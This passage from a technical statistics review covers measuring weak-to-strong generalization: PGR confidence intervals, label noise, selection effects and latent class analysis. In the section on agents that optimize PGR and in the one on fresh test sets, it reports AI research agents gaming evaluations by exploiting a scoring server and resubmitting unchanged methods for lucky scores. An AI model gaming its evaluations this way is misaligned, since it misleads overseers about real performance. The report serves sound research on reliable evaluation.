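If q is 12%, the standard error is about 1.1 points, so the measured gap of 3 points could easily have been 1.9 or 4.1. Even if the student's gain stayed at 3.9 points, the PGR would be 2.1 with the smaller gap and 0.95 with the larger one.

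Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* why such scores are so unstable. A ratio grows without bound as its denominator approaches zero, so if the denominator follows a normal distribution, the ratio has no expected value or variance. In the extreme case where the numerator and denominator are independent and both centre on zero, the average of many ratios is no more reliable than a single one.

### An interval for PGR

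Fieller's method, which dates from 1940, gets around this by testing possible values of the ratio one at a time. If the true PGR is ρ, then the student's gain minus ρ times the ceiling's gain should be zero, apart from chance. The test statistic is

T = (student's gain − ρ × ceiling's gain) / √(V₁ − 2ρC + ρ²V₂)

where V₁ and V₂ are the squared standard errors of the two gains and C is their covariance. The 95% interval contains every ρ for which T lies between −1.96 and 1.96.

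Suppose that, in the example, the supervisor and the ceiling differ on 120 items, meaning that exactly one of them is right, and that the student differs from each of them in this way on 121 items. The interval then runs from 0.67 to 3.6, so the data are consistent both with a student that recovered two thirds of the gap and with one that far exceeded the ceiling. A wider gap between the supervisor and the ceiling makes the interval much narrower. If the supervisor, student and ceiling have accuracies of 0.70, 0.82 and 0.90 on the same number of items, with plausible rates of disagreement, the PGR of 0.60 has an interval of about 0.49 to 0.71.

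If the gap between supervisor and ceiling is not significantly different from zero, Fieller's method gives an unbounded interval. In the example, this would happen at any gap below about 2.1 points. An unbounded interval is awkward to publish, but Franz cites a theorem that any method that always returns a finite interval can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence. Reporting only the datasets with finite intervals doesn't solve the problem, because those intervals can miss the true value much more than 5% of the time.

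The paired bootstrap is easier to program. A researcher draws 1,000 items at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and calculates the PGR on that draw. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. All three models must be scored on the same draw, because they tend to get the same items wrong and because the supervisor's accuracy appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. *Mind the Band* (2026), a study of image models, uses 5,000 joint draws for a score with the same form as PGR. But the ordinary bootstrap always gives a finite interval, so it is unsafe when the gap is close to zero. Franz describes a version that avoids this problem by resampling T instead of the ratio.

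Related items should be drawn together. When researchers split multiple-choice questions into two-way items, for example, 1,000 items may come from only 500 questions. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) reports that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, was 1.34 points when he allowed for the grouping and 0.44 when he didn't.

### Testing the student against the ceiling

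When ρ is 1, the supervisor's accuracy cancels out of Fieller's formula, leaving the student's accuracy minus the ceiling's. Super-recovery can therefore be tested without calculating a ratio.

The exact paired test uses only the items on which one of the two models is right and the other wrong. In the example there are 121 such items, and the student is right on 65 of them and the other model on 56. If the models were equally accurate, each item would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 47% of the time. A PGR of 1.3 is therefore no evidence that the student is better. For significance at the 5% level, the student would have to be right on 72 items and the other model on 49, a lead of 2.3 points.

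Published accuracies alone give a much less precise comparison than paired results. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate tests would raise the standard error from 1.1 points to 2.0. Miller recommends publishing paired differences and their standard errors, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can.

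Detecting a small lead requires a large test set. With 12% disagreement, a researcher needs about 9,400 items for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of one point. Many test sets are much smaller. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for paired comparisons, cites earlier work showing that many standard language tests are too small to reliably detect the effects that papers claim.

### The cost of random label errors

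As shown earlier, independent label errors shrink every gap by the factor 1 − 2e but do not shrink the noise. In a two-way task, when two models give different answers, exactly one of them matches the label, even if the label is wrong. Label errors therefore don't change the rate of disagreement, and the standard error stays almost exactly the same.

If 10% of the labels are wrong, the gaps shrink to 0.8 of their true size, and the test needs 1/0.8² ≈ 1.6 times as many items to be equally informative. If 16% of preference labels are wrong, it needs 2.2 times as many. In the running example, 10% label errors would on average reduce the ceiling's gain from 3.0 points to 2.4 and the student's from 3.9 to 3.1. The PGR would still be 1.3, but its interval would widen to 0.52–8.4.

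The same loss occurs when training uses noisy grades. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the factor by which these errors scale the learning signal in reinforcement learning. It is one minus the sum of the false negative and false positive rates, or 1 − 2e when both rates equal e.

### Variation between training runs

These intervals treat the three models as fixed, but retraining with a different random seed, which sets random choices such as the order of the examples, would produce slightly different models. In the preference experiments by Le and colleagues, the standard deviation between runs was up to 0.77 points. If the student and the ceiling both vary that much, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the same as from the draw of items in the example. *Mind the Band* therefore treats the smallest differences between single runs as noise even when the bootstrap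 interval excludes zero.

A full confidence interval has to resample both runs and test items, because repeating runs on the same test set does not capture the uncertainty from the choice of items. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that interpret images and video, found standard deviations below half a point across three seeds, but warns against using them to compare models because they leave out this larger uncertainty.

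Fine-tuning seeds may also matter less than pretraining. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports that when seven pretrained models were each fine-tuned 14 times, differences between the pretrained models accounted for 90% of the variance in how well the results generalized. Those seven were chosen to cover the full range, but pretraining also mattered more than fine-tuning in a random sample of 43. A weak-to-strong study that fine-tunes one pretrained student many times can therefore give a precise result for that student but little information about similar ones.

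When a study combines several supervisors with several students, the pairs share models, so twelve pairs made from seven models are not twelve independent results. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) averages recovery scores over pairs of models and gives intervals calculated by resampling the pairs and by resampling the models. In one control condition, resampling the pairs gave a range of −162 to −137, while resampling the models gave −185 to −116, nearly three times as wide.

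### Averaging over datasets

A single dataset with a tiny gap between its lower and upper comparison scores can distort an average PGR. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to give false answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained simple classifiers called probes to find the right answer in the models' activations, and scored the probes with a version of PGR. On a dataset about authors, the lower and upper comparison scores both rounded to 0.64, and the PGRs of nine probing methods ranged from −23.80 to 5.38.

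The best method overall has a plain average PGR of 0.27 across eleven datasets. Mallen and colleagues instead averaged the underlying scores first and then calculated one ratio, which gave 0.75. This weights each dataset in proportion to its gap, so the authors dataset has almost no influence. Burns and colleagues took the median over their language tasks, which also resists extreme values but counts a dataset with a one-point gap as much as one with a thirty-point gap. The ratio of averages is usually the better summary, but a few datasets with large gaps can dominate it, so readers also need the three accuracies for each dataset.

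### Choosing the best result

All these intervals are valid only if researchers chose what to report before seeing the scores. In a constructed example, researchers train the same student 150 times, and its test accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs. The best run will typically score about 1.3 points above the average. Reporting that run instead of the average adds 0.07 to the PGR if the gap is 20 points, and 0.44 if it is 3.

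Some of this advantage may disappear on another test. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a finding that seeds that did better on one test set did no better on average on a second, with a correlation of 3.1%. Its own experiments, on a different measure, gave correlations of 45.5% and 96.3%, so a run's high score is sometimes due to chance rather than a better model.

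Researchers can also choose when to stop training. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping at the step with the best score against the reference labels raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by 10 compared with using the weak labels to decide when to stop. Much of this gain is probably real, because students often got worse late in training, as they did on the preference data. But someone supervising a stronger system would have no reference labels to identify the best step. Burns and colleagues called this cheating and did not count it as a valid method. They also noted that their best accuracies may be slightly too high because the evaluations were noisy.

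"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" scored students against the reference labels many times while developing its methods. To limit the effect of this repeated scoring on its results, it kept both GPT-4 (its largest model) and about half of the language tasks out of development.

### Agents that optimize PGR

Selection was much more intense in the automated experiment by Wen and colleagues, where agents raised PGR on chat preferences to 0.97, from 0.23 with human tuning. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The training labels came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test set combined held-out items from those datasets with items from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

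The nine agents worked for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and shared their findings and code. They could not see the training or test labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked, and it returned a PGR each time. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions reduced abuse only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

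The researchers concluded that the test set had in effect become a validation set, data used to choose between methods. In an extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, kept the best-scoring model and used it to train the next generation. Some agents also exploited the scoring system, and Anthropic says it detected and disqualified those entries.

Luck alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it could easily explain the difference between 0.97 and the 0.93 scored by another of the agents' methods. The human baseline was also the best of several attempts, though a week of tuning by hand gave far fewer chances to benefit from noise.

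The tests on other tasks are more informative. Wen and colleagues took two methods from the chat experiment and applied them to judging solutions to mathematics and coding problems, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still twice the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. That method relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker for code.

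The method that brought no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4 treats weak labels as noisy reports of an unknown true label. It had scored 0.78 in the chat experiment. Wen and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear gain to the weak signal they got when they asked the model to choose between two replies, and they suspect that a better way of asking would have helped. The trial tested only one method with one simple way of asking, so it provides little evidence about the agents' other ideas.

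### Selecting for the answer key's mistakes

When the reference labels contain errors, selecting students by score can also favor those that repeat the errors. A student gains a point when it starts repeating a label's error, just as it does when it corrects its own mistake, so anyone choosing by score alone cannot tell the two changes apart.

In the earlier constructed case, 10% of the labels are wrong at random, the supervisor's measured accuracy is 0.66 and the ceiling's is 0.82. One method produces a student with a true accuracy of 0.82, a measured accuracy of 0.756 and a PGR of 0.60. A second method's student has a true accuracy of 0.80 but repeats half of the label errors, so its measured accuracy is also 0.80. Its measured PGR is 0.875, so a search guided by that score would choose the second method, although its true PGR is 0.50.

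*Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback-truth gap* (2026) provides some evidence that learners drift towards flawed feedback. In 90 machine-learning conditions, the models tended to fit the feedback better than the truth. This gap grew with noise and disappeared with clean labels or strong regularization, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data.

This effect could have been large in the chat experiment. Land and Bikel flagged 10% of the items in RewardBench 2 and 32% in the hardest chat section of RM-Bench, and the agents optimized against labels from both. No one has published a count of how many of those errors the best students repeated, so the true PGR could be lower than 0.97, or higher if the ceiling model learned more of the errors than the students did.

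### Fresh test sets

The usual reply is that machine-learning researchers have reused test sets for years with surprisingly little harm. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this with AI agents on eight datasets. They found that an agent's successful strategy usually fitted into a 32-token prompt, and that a fresh agent given this prompt could largely reproduce the result without seeing any validation scores. A prompt that short has little room for accidental details of a test set.

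In another experiment, the agent was told only whether each submission had beaten its previous best. This worked at least as well as giving it the full score, and it made it possible to calculate a bound on the error in measured accuracy. With 5,000 validation items, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the measured accuracy is within 2.4 points of the true rate of agreement with the labels at the first improvement and within 4.7 at the seventh, with 95% confidence overall. These bounds are tight enough to be reassuring about large gains but loose for PGR, since 4.7 points is nearly a quarter of a 20-point gap.

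The result depends on how the agents search. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Small validation sets are also risky. *cua-speedrun* (2026) describes an agent that used results from six models to search for a way to predict a model's score on a full set of tasks from 32 of them. Over 34 attempts, the validation error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

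Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) later used separate data for each stage of selection in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, by improving scores on several benchmarks. The team then used a hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and a separate series of simulated conversations to test the winner. For all ten problems, the method with the top search score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Searching on only one benchmark did not produce a method that generalized.

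Chen and colleagues warn that the best of about 150 noisy scores is biased upwards. They detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

Testing on fresh items removes the benefit of luck, including accidental matches with isolated label errors, but it does not correct for mistakes that the labellers make consistently, because new items from the same source will contain them too. Bertran and colleagues used eight tasks, one of which was to predict preferences in HH-RLHF, the dataset in which an audit found many doubtful labels. The held-out items came from the same dataset, so good agreement between validation and held-out scores could not show whether the models had learned the labellers' consistent mistakes.

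Testing on data labelled by a different process is a stronger check. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics, which is better evidence for it than another high score on chat preferences would be, because the correctness of a solution does not depend on a labeller's taste. Testing on different data within the same subject can still miss problems. Wen and colleagues found that some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also scored well on their out-of-distribution tests, and they recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

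## Estimating accuracy without gold labels: latent class analysis

A new test set from the same source would still contain the labellers' consistent mistakes. Medical researchers have a similar problem when the established test for a disease makes errors. One of their remedies is *latent class analysis*, which assumes that every test is fallible and estimates each test's accuracy from how the tests agree and disagree. "Latent" means hidden, because the data do not show which patients are truly ill. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the reference label would be one more fallible source, alongside the supervisor, the student and the ceiling.

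### When the reference test errs

Researchers normally evaluate a new diagnostic test by giving it to the same patients as a reference test and counting every disagreement as an error by the new test. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) mentions an early case that resembles AI evaluation. A computer program for diagnosing asthma and other lung diseases appeared to make more errors than it did, because its evaluators took a physician's diagnosis as correct.

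Researchers who know how often the reference test errs can correct for it with simple formulas, but they usually don't know. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles and describes several ways to use multiple imperfect tests together. In discrepancy analysis, only patients with conflicting results get a third test, which decides the verdict. This gives biased estimates, and two tests that agree can both be wrong. Audits that reread only disputed labels have the same weakness. Other researchers combine the tests by a fixed rule or ask a panel of experts. All these methods give each patient a single verdict, which is then treated as the truth. Latent class analysis instead gives each patient a probability of being ill.

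### The two-class model

Suppose that every patient either has the disease or does not. Let *p* be the prevalence, the share of patients who have it, and let Se and Sp be a test's sensitivity and specificity. With three tests, each patient has a pattern of results, such as positive, positive, negative. A patient with the disease produces that pattern with probability Se₁ × Se₂ × (1 − Se₃). A patient without it produces the same pattern with probability (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × Sp₃. Over all patients,

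P(+, +, −) = p × Se₁ × Se₂ × (1 − Se₃) + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × Sp₃

The other seven patterns have similar formulas. Researchers observe how often each pattern occurs and look for the values of p, Se and Sp that best reproduce those frequencies.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only under *conditional independence*, the assumption that once a patient's true state is known, one test's error doesn't help predict another's. The tests can still agree often, because they respond to the same disease. *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (Pepe and Janes, 2005) points out that the model attributes any correlation between tests to the disease. Under the model, a strong correlation between two tests therefore implies that both are accurate, so tests that share errors look more accurate than they are.

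### How many tests are enough

K binary tests can produce 2^K patterns of results. The pattern frequencies add up to 1, so they give 2^K − 1 independent equations. The 2K + 1 unknowns are the sensitivity and specificity of each test, plus the prevalence.

| Tests | Equations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 |

In a single population, three tests are therefore the minimum. Even with enough equations, the solution may not be unique. For example, if one of three tests is no better than chance, its results are unrelated to those of the other two, and many different sets of values fit equally well.

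With three tests, there are also no equations left over to check the model, so the data cannot show whether conditional independence holds. Pepe and Janes applied the model to three hearing tests for which the patients' true condition was known. The model estimated a prevalence of 54%, but the true prevalence was 42%.

Hui and Walter showed that two tests are enough if researchers give both to two populations with different prevalences. Each population supplies three equations, for a total of six, and there are six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences. Besides conditional independence, the method requires each test to have the same error rates in both populations. In general, R tests with constant error rates need at least R/(2^(R−1) − 1) populations, which is two populations for two tests and one for three.

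Their example compares two tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in a school district and a sanatorium.

| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |

From these eight counts, Hui and Walter estimated a prevalence of 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. They estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. The sanatorium study had also identified 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture. In that group, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%.

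The match is close, which is somewhat surprising because Mantoux and Tine are both skin tests. Hui and Walter thought independence was a reasonable assumption for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Any tendency for the two skin tests to miss the same patients must have been too weak to distort the estimates much. The culture results could not show whether the tests tended to give false positives for the same people.

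### Three sources worked by hand

The algebra is simplest when each source is equally accurate on positive and negative items. Let *a* be a source's accuracy and let b = 2a − 1, so that b is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a source that is always right. On a two-way item, two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Substituting a = (1 + b)/2 turns this into

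2 × agreement − 1 = b₁b₂

Calculating the left side requires no true labels. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this relation to estimate the accuracy of noisy labelling rules. Three sources form three pairs, which give three equations for the three values of b.

In a constructed example, a supervisor, a student and the reference labels agree at these rates:

| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
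|---|---|---|
| Student and supervisor | 0.675 | 0.35 |
| Student and reference | 0.815 | 0.63 |
| Supervisor and reference | 0.725 | 0.45 |

To isolate the student, multiply the two products that include it and divide by the third:

b² = 0.35 × 0.63 / 0.45 = 0.49

The student's b is therefore 0.7 and its accuracy 0.85. The same steps give b = 0.5 for the supervisor and b = 0.9 for the reference labels, so their accuracies are 0.75 and 0.95. Ordinary scoring would give 0.815 for the student and 0.725 for the supervisor, because it treats the 5% of reference labels that are wrong as correct.

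Latent class estimates of accuracy are less precise than scores against true labels. With 1,000 items, each of the three estimated accuracies has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for a student scored on true labels.

### Why right and wrong can swap

Taking the square root does not determine the sign of b. Values of −0.7, −0.5 and −0.9 produce the same agreement rates as 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9, but correspond to accuracies of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.05. The agreement rates are therefore the same whether the three sources are good or usually wrong in the same direction.

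The full model has the same ambiguity. Swapping the names of the two classes changes the prevalence p to 1 − p, each sensitivity to one minus the old specificity, and each specificity to one minus the old sensitivity, but every pattern of results keeps the same probability. Hui and Walter rule out this mirror solution by assuming that sensitivity plus specificity exceeds 1 for the established test, which means that it gives a positive result more often to patients who have the disease than to those who don't.

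This is a weak requirement. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked language models to judge whether answers were correct. A one-billion-parameter model accepted 79% of the wrong answers but still met the requirement because it accepted 88% of the right ones.

Only one informative source has to be assumed better than chance. If the reference labels are better than chance, a student that tends to disagree with them must be worse than chance. The assumption of conditional independence matters much more in practice.

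### Error rates that differ by class

When sensitivity and specificity differ, covariance takes the place of agreement. The covariance of two sources is the share of items that both label positive, minus the share expected if their labels were unrelated. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, who apply the three-test model to AI judges, write it as

covariance of sources 1 and 2 = p(1 − p) × J₁ × J₂

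where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This has the same product form as before, so three covariances give p(1 − p)J² for each source.

Separating p from J requires one more number. For each item, we subtract each source's average label from its label for that item (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and multiply the three differences, then average these products over all items. Under the model, this average equals p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) × J₁ × J₂ × J₃. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the three covariances cancels every J and leaves an expression in p alone. Pepe and Janes, who derived an equivalent solution, noted with some surprise that the prevalence estimate does not directly depend on how often each test is positive.

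The remaining steps are short. A source's sensitivity is its share of positive labels plus (1 − p)J, and its specificity follows from J.

### Fitting larger models

With more than three sources there are more equations than unknowns, and no set of values matches every observed frequency exactly. A common way to find the best fit is *expectation–maximization*, which alternates between estimating the true labels and updating the error rates.

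It starts from rough values for p and for each source's sensitivity and specificity. From these it calculates the probability that each item is positive, given its pattern of labels. Take the accuracies from the three-source example, and suppose that half of all items are positive. If the reference label is positive but the supervisor and the student both answer negative, the probability that the item is positive is

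(0.95 × 0.25 × 0.15) / (0.95 × 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.75 × 0.85) = 0.53

The item then counts as 0.53 of a positive and 0.47 of a negative. The new estimate of p is the average of these probabilities over all items, and a source's new sensitivity is the share of the fractional positives that it labelled positive. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

In this example, if a ceiling model with an accuracy of 0.90 also answered negative, the probability would fall from 0.53 to 0.11. Three models can therefore outweigh a reference label that is more accurate than any of them. This is reasonable if their errors are independent, but if all three made the same mistake, the calculation rejects a correct label.

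Expectation–maximization can also converge on values that fit better than any nearby values but are not the best overall. The usual precaution is to run it from many starting points and keep the best-fitting result.

Bayesian versions combine the data with a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, used a prior with a 95% chance that one test's specificity exceeded 74%. They also required each test's sensitivity to be no lower than one minus its specificity, which rules out the mirror solution. A prior can help when the data are limited, for example if an earlier audit gives a rough error rate for the reference labels, but the estimates then depend partly on that audit.

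### Five tests for one infection

The campylobacter study mentioned earlier is a careful example of latent class analysis. Asselineau and colleagues used the traditional culture, a DNA test, and three tests that detect campylobacter proteins by an immune reaction.

Five tests give 32 possible patterns of results, but only 17 occurred, and only 10 of those occurred in three or more patients. All five tests were negative for 83.8% of patients and positive for 6.6%, so most of the information about errors came from about 60 patients.

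Asselineau and colleagues first assumed conditional independence. That model predicted that 34 patients would have five positive results, but 41 did, and every overall test of fit rejected the model. They then added a random quantity for each patient that shifts the results of the three immune tests together, since tests for the same proteins may fail on the same samples. The revised model predicted 40 patients with five positive results and narrowly passed the overall tests of fit. More detailed checks still found unexplained agreement within two pairs of tests.

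| | Culture as reference | Latent class model |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 9.0% | 10.5% (8.4 to 13.3) |
| Sensitivity of the culture | 100% by definition | 82.1% (70.2 to 90.1) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. At a prevalence of 10.5%, about 65 of the 623 patients were infected, and the culture missed about twelve of them. The two best newer tests, Ridascreen and Premier Campy, had estimated sensitivities of 98.5% and 97.2% and specificities of 97.9% and 99.1%. Using the culture as the reference underestimated the share of the newer tests' positive results that were true infections by 12% to 18%.

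Nobody knows which patients were infected, so these estimates cannot be checked directly, but there are good reasons to find them plausible. The bacteria are fragile, which explains why the culture missed some infections, and removing any one of the immune tests changed the results little. Asselineau and colleagues add that the method suits infections because a bacterium is either present or not. For a vaguer condition, the two statistical classes may not correspond to what doctors mean by the disease.

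### Four fallible sources

A two-way weak-to-strong experiment already produces the data that a latent class model needs. For every test item there are four labels, from the supervisor, the student, the ceiling and the reference. They form 16 patterns and supply 15 equations for nine unknowns: the share of truly positive items, plus four sensitivities and four specificities. Each model's accuracy is then

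accuracy = p × Se + (1 − p) × Sp

and these accuracies go into the usual PGR formula. The result is a PGR in which no source counts as true, together with an estimate of how often the reference labels are wrong. It requires no new labelling, only the models' saved answers.

Two constructed examples show how much this would change. The first adds a ceiling with an accuracy of 0.90 to the three sources worked by hand. The latent class model would return accuracies of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.90, which give a PGR of 0.67. Scored against the reference labels, the accuracies are 0.725, 0.815 and 0.860, but the PGR is still 0.67. Independent errors in the reference labels cancel out of PGR when they are equally common in both classes, so the model corrects the accuracies and leaves the PGR unchanged.

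The second example is the earlier one in which the key marks 20% of truly positive items as negative and makes no other errors. The measured PGR was 0.50 and the true PGR was 0.60. The covariances are 0.064 for student and supervisor, 0.128 for student and reference, and 0.080 for supervisor and reference. For the student, p(1 − p)J² is 0.064 × 0.128 / 0.080 = 0.1024. The three-way quantity is zero, so p is 0.5 and J is 0.64. With equal classes, accuracy is (1 + J)/2, or 0.82. The estimated accuracies of the supervisor and the ceiling are 0.70 and 0.90, which gives the true PGR of 0.60.

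A simpler calculation gives the same answer. The covariances of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling with the reference label are 0.080, 0.128 and 0.160. Using these in place of accuracies in the PGR formula gives 0.048/0.080 = 0.60, because the reference label's J and the factor p(1 − p) cancel. This works when the two classes are about equally common and each model's errors are independent of the reference label's errors. The models' errors can be correlated with one another, whereas the latent class model requires independence among all four sources.

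When its assumption holds, the basic latent class model therefore adds little if the goal is only to estimate PGR. It would mainly be useful for estimating the accuracies themselves, which would show a researcher whether the student has become more accurate than the reference labels. This cannot be determined from any score against those labels. The six spare equations would also allow a test of fit, like the one that revealed the shared errors among the immune tests.

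### What the model would assume

The independence assumption is the most doubtful, because the student learns from the supervisor's labels and the ceiling model learns from labels of the same kind as the reference labels. Burns and colleagues often observed that a student agreed with its supervisor more than the supervisor agreed with the reference labels. Under the symmetric model, this is possible only if the student is more accurate than the reference labels. A researcher who fitted the model to such data might therefore conclude that it was, when the student had only copied its supervisor's mistakes.

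Differences in item difficulty also violate the independence assumption, even if no source has learned from another. All four sources are more likely to be wrong on a hard item, so their errors occur together. Extended models allow for shared errors, as in the campylobacter study, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues note that models with different forms of dependence can fit the data equally well but give different accuracy estimates.

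The latent class model also requires every item to have a single true label from two possible classes. This requirement fits judging whether an answer is correct better than choosing between two replies. The hidden class is whatever best explains the agreement among the sources, and in preference data that might be length. If the labellers and all three models tend to favour longer replies, the hidden class could represent "longer" instead of "better", and the accuracy estimates for all four sources would be misleadingly high. Chess puzzles have many possible moves, so they need a version with more classes.

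Hui and Walter's design might work with fewer sources, perhaps just the student and the reference label, but it requires two test sets that differ in prevalence and on which each source has the same sensitivity and specificity. The language test sets in the original experiments were balanced, so their prevalences hardly differ. Dropping items with a negative reference label from one set would not help, because it would remove some mislabelled true positives and so raise the reference label's sensitivity in that set alone. Two datasets on different subjects might differ enough in prevalence, but the student's accuracy would probably differ as well.

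### Uses on AI models so far

No published study appears to use latent class analysis to score a weak-to-strong experiment. The agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment used a related idea to train students, but still scored the students against the reference labels.

The closest theoretical work is *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026), which studies how to choose among several weak supervisors. Li and Cai consider models that infer each supervisor's reliability from agreement among the supervisors. They argue that reliability is the wrong thing to measure, because a student absorbs some of a supervisor's errors and filters out others. They also prove a limit on what unlabelled data can reveal. In one example, the supervisors and students produce identical outputs in two situations, but a student's average squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's in the first and 3 lower in the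 second. Nobody could tell whether training had helped without true labels or further assumptions.

Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, adapted Hui and Walter's latent class method to evaluate classifiers. They trained two models on different columns of the same data to imitate separate tests, and when they had only one population, they split it statistically into two. Using different inputs may make shared errors less likely, but a statistical split could well separate easy cases from hard ones, and then the error rates would differ between the two halves.

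*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) used 20 to 100 labelled examples alongside 1,000 unlabelled ones. Its method uses each classifier's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers and estimates how those probabilities vary together within each class. The resulting performance estimates had errors 5.1 times smaller than estimates from the labelled examples alone. A small set of trusted labels also identifies which class is which.

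Results without any labels are less encouraging. Zhang and Martinez asked seven models to judge the same answers ten times each, under several conditions, and fitted a statistical model that assumed independent errors. The statistical model's 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers missed the value based on human labels in all 42 settings. On the main set of questions, ten judgments from one model contained no more information than one or two independent judgments, so sampling one model repeatedly cannot supply the extra sources the method needs. Ameur and colleagues recommend having people check a random sample by default, and using a panel of AI judges only as a supplement.

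Dropping the independence assumption altogether leaves much weaker conclusions. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that language models share so much training data that agreement can only place bounds on their accuracy. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses logic alone. If two judges disagree about which tasks a third model completed correctly, they cannot both be perfect. This can prove that at least one judge falls below a required standard, but not which one. In the three-source example, the student and the reference label disagree on 18.5% of items, so their error rates add up to at least 18.5%. That disagreement is consistent both with perfect reference labels and a student accuracy of 0.815, and with a perfect student and reference labels that are wrong on 18.5% of items.

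## When models and labels share errors

A latent class model that assumes conditional independence overestimates the accuracy of sources that share errors. Pepe and Janes wrote in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails. The training procedure in a weak-to-strong experiment makes this failure likely.

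### Where shared errors come from

Every pair of sources has a reason to make some of the same mistakes.

| Pair | Reason for shared errors |
|---|---|
| Student and supervisor | The student trains on the supervisor's labels |
| Ceiling and reference | The ceiling trains on labels from the process that produced the test labels |
| Supervisor and reference | The supervisor trains on labels from that process too |
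| Supervisor and ceiling | Both can learn the same labelling errors |
| Student and ceiling | They start as the same pretrained model |
| Student and reference | The supervisor can pass on labelling errors that it learned |

Burns and colleagues used models that had all learned from the same pretraining data, so a misconception common in that data could appear in all three.

Errors shared by student and supervisor are the best studied. The high agreement between the two fell when Burns and colleagues added the training term that rewards confidence, mainly because students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few settings, students trained with this term agreed more with the reference labels than with the supervisor's labels, even though they had trained only on the supervisor's.

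Students copy some kinds of supervisor error more than others. Burns and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal features of SciQ questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly. The student barely improved on the supervisor. The researchers then randomly flipped enough reference labels to match the supervisor's error rate. A student trained on those labels became much more accurate than the labels were. When the researchers combined the two kinds of error, the student filtered out the random errors but kept the supervisor's.

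Another test added the supervisor's verdict to each prompt, so the student could copy it without learning anything about the question. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term.

A supervisor's error rate is a poor guide to how many of its errors a student will share, and an estimate from one experiment may not apply to another. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be much better at imitating people than their students were at imitating small models. If so, shared errors would be more common when people supervise those future models than in today's experiments.

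### The three-source example with copying

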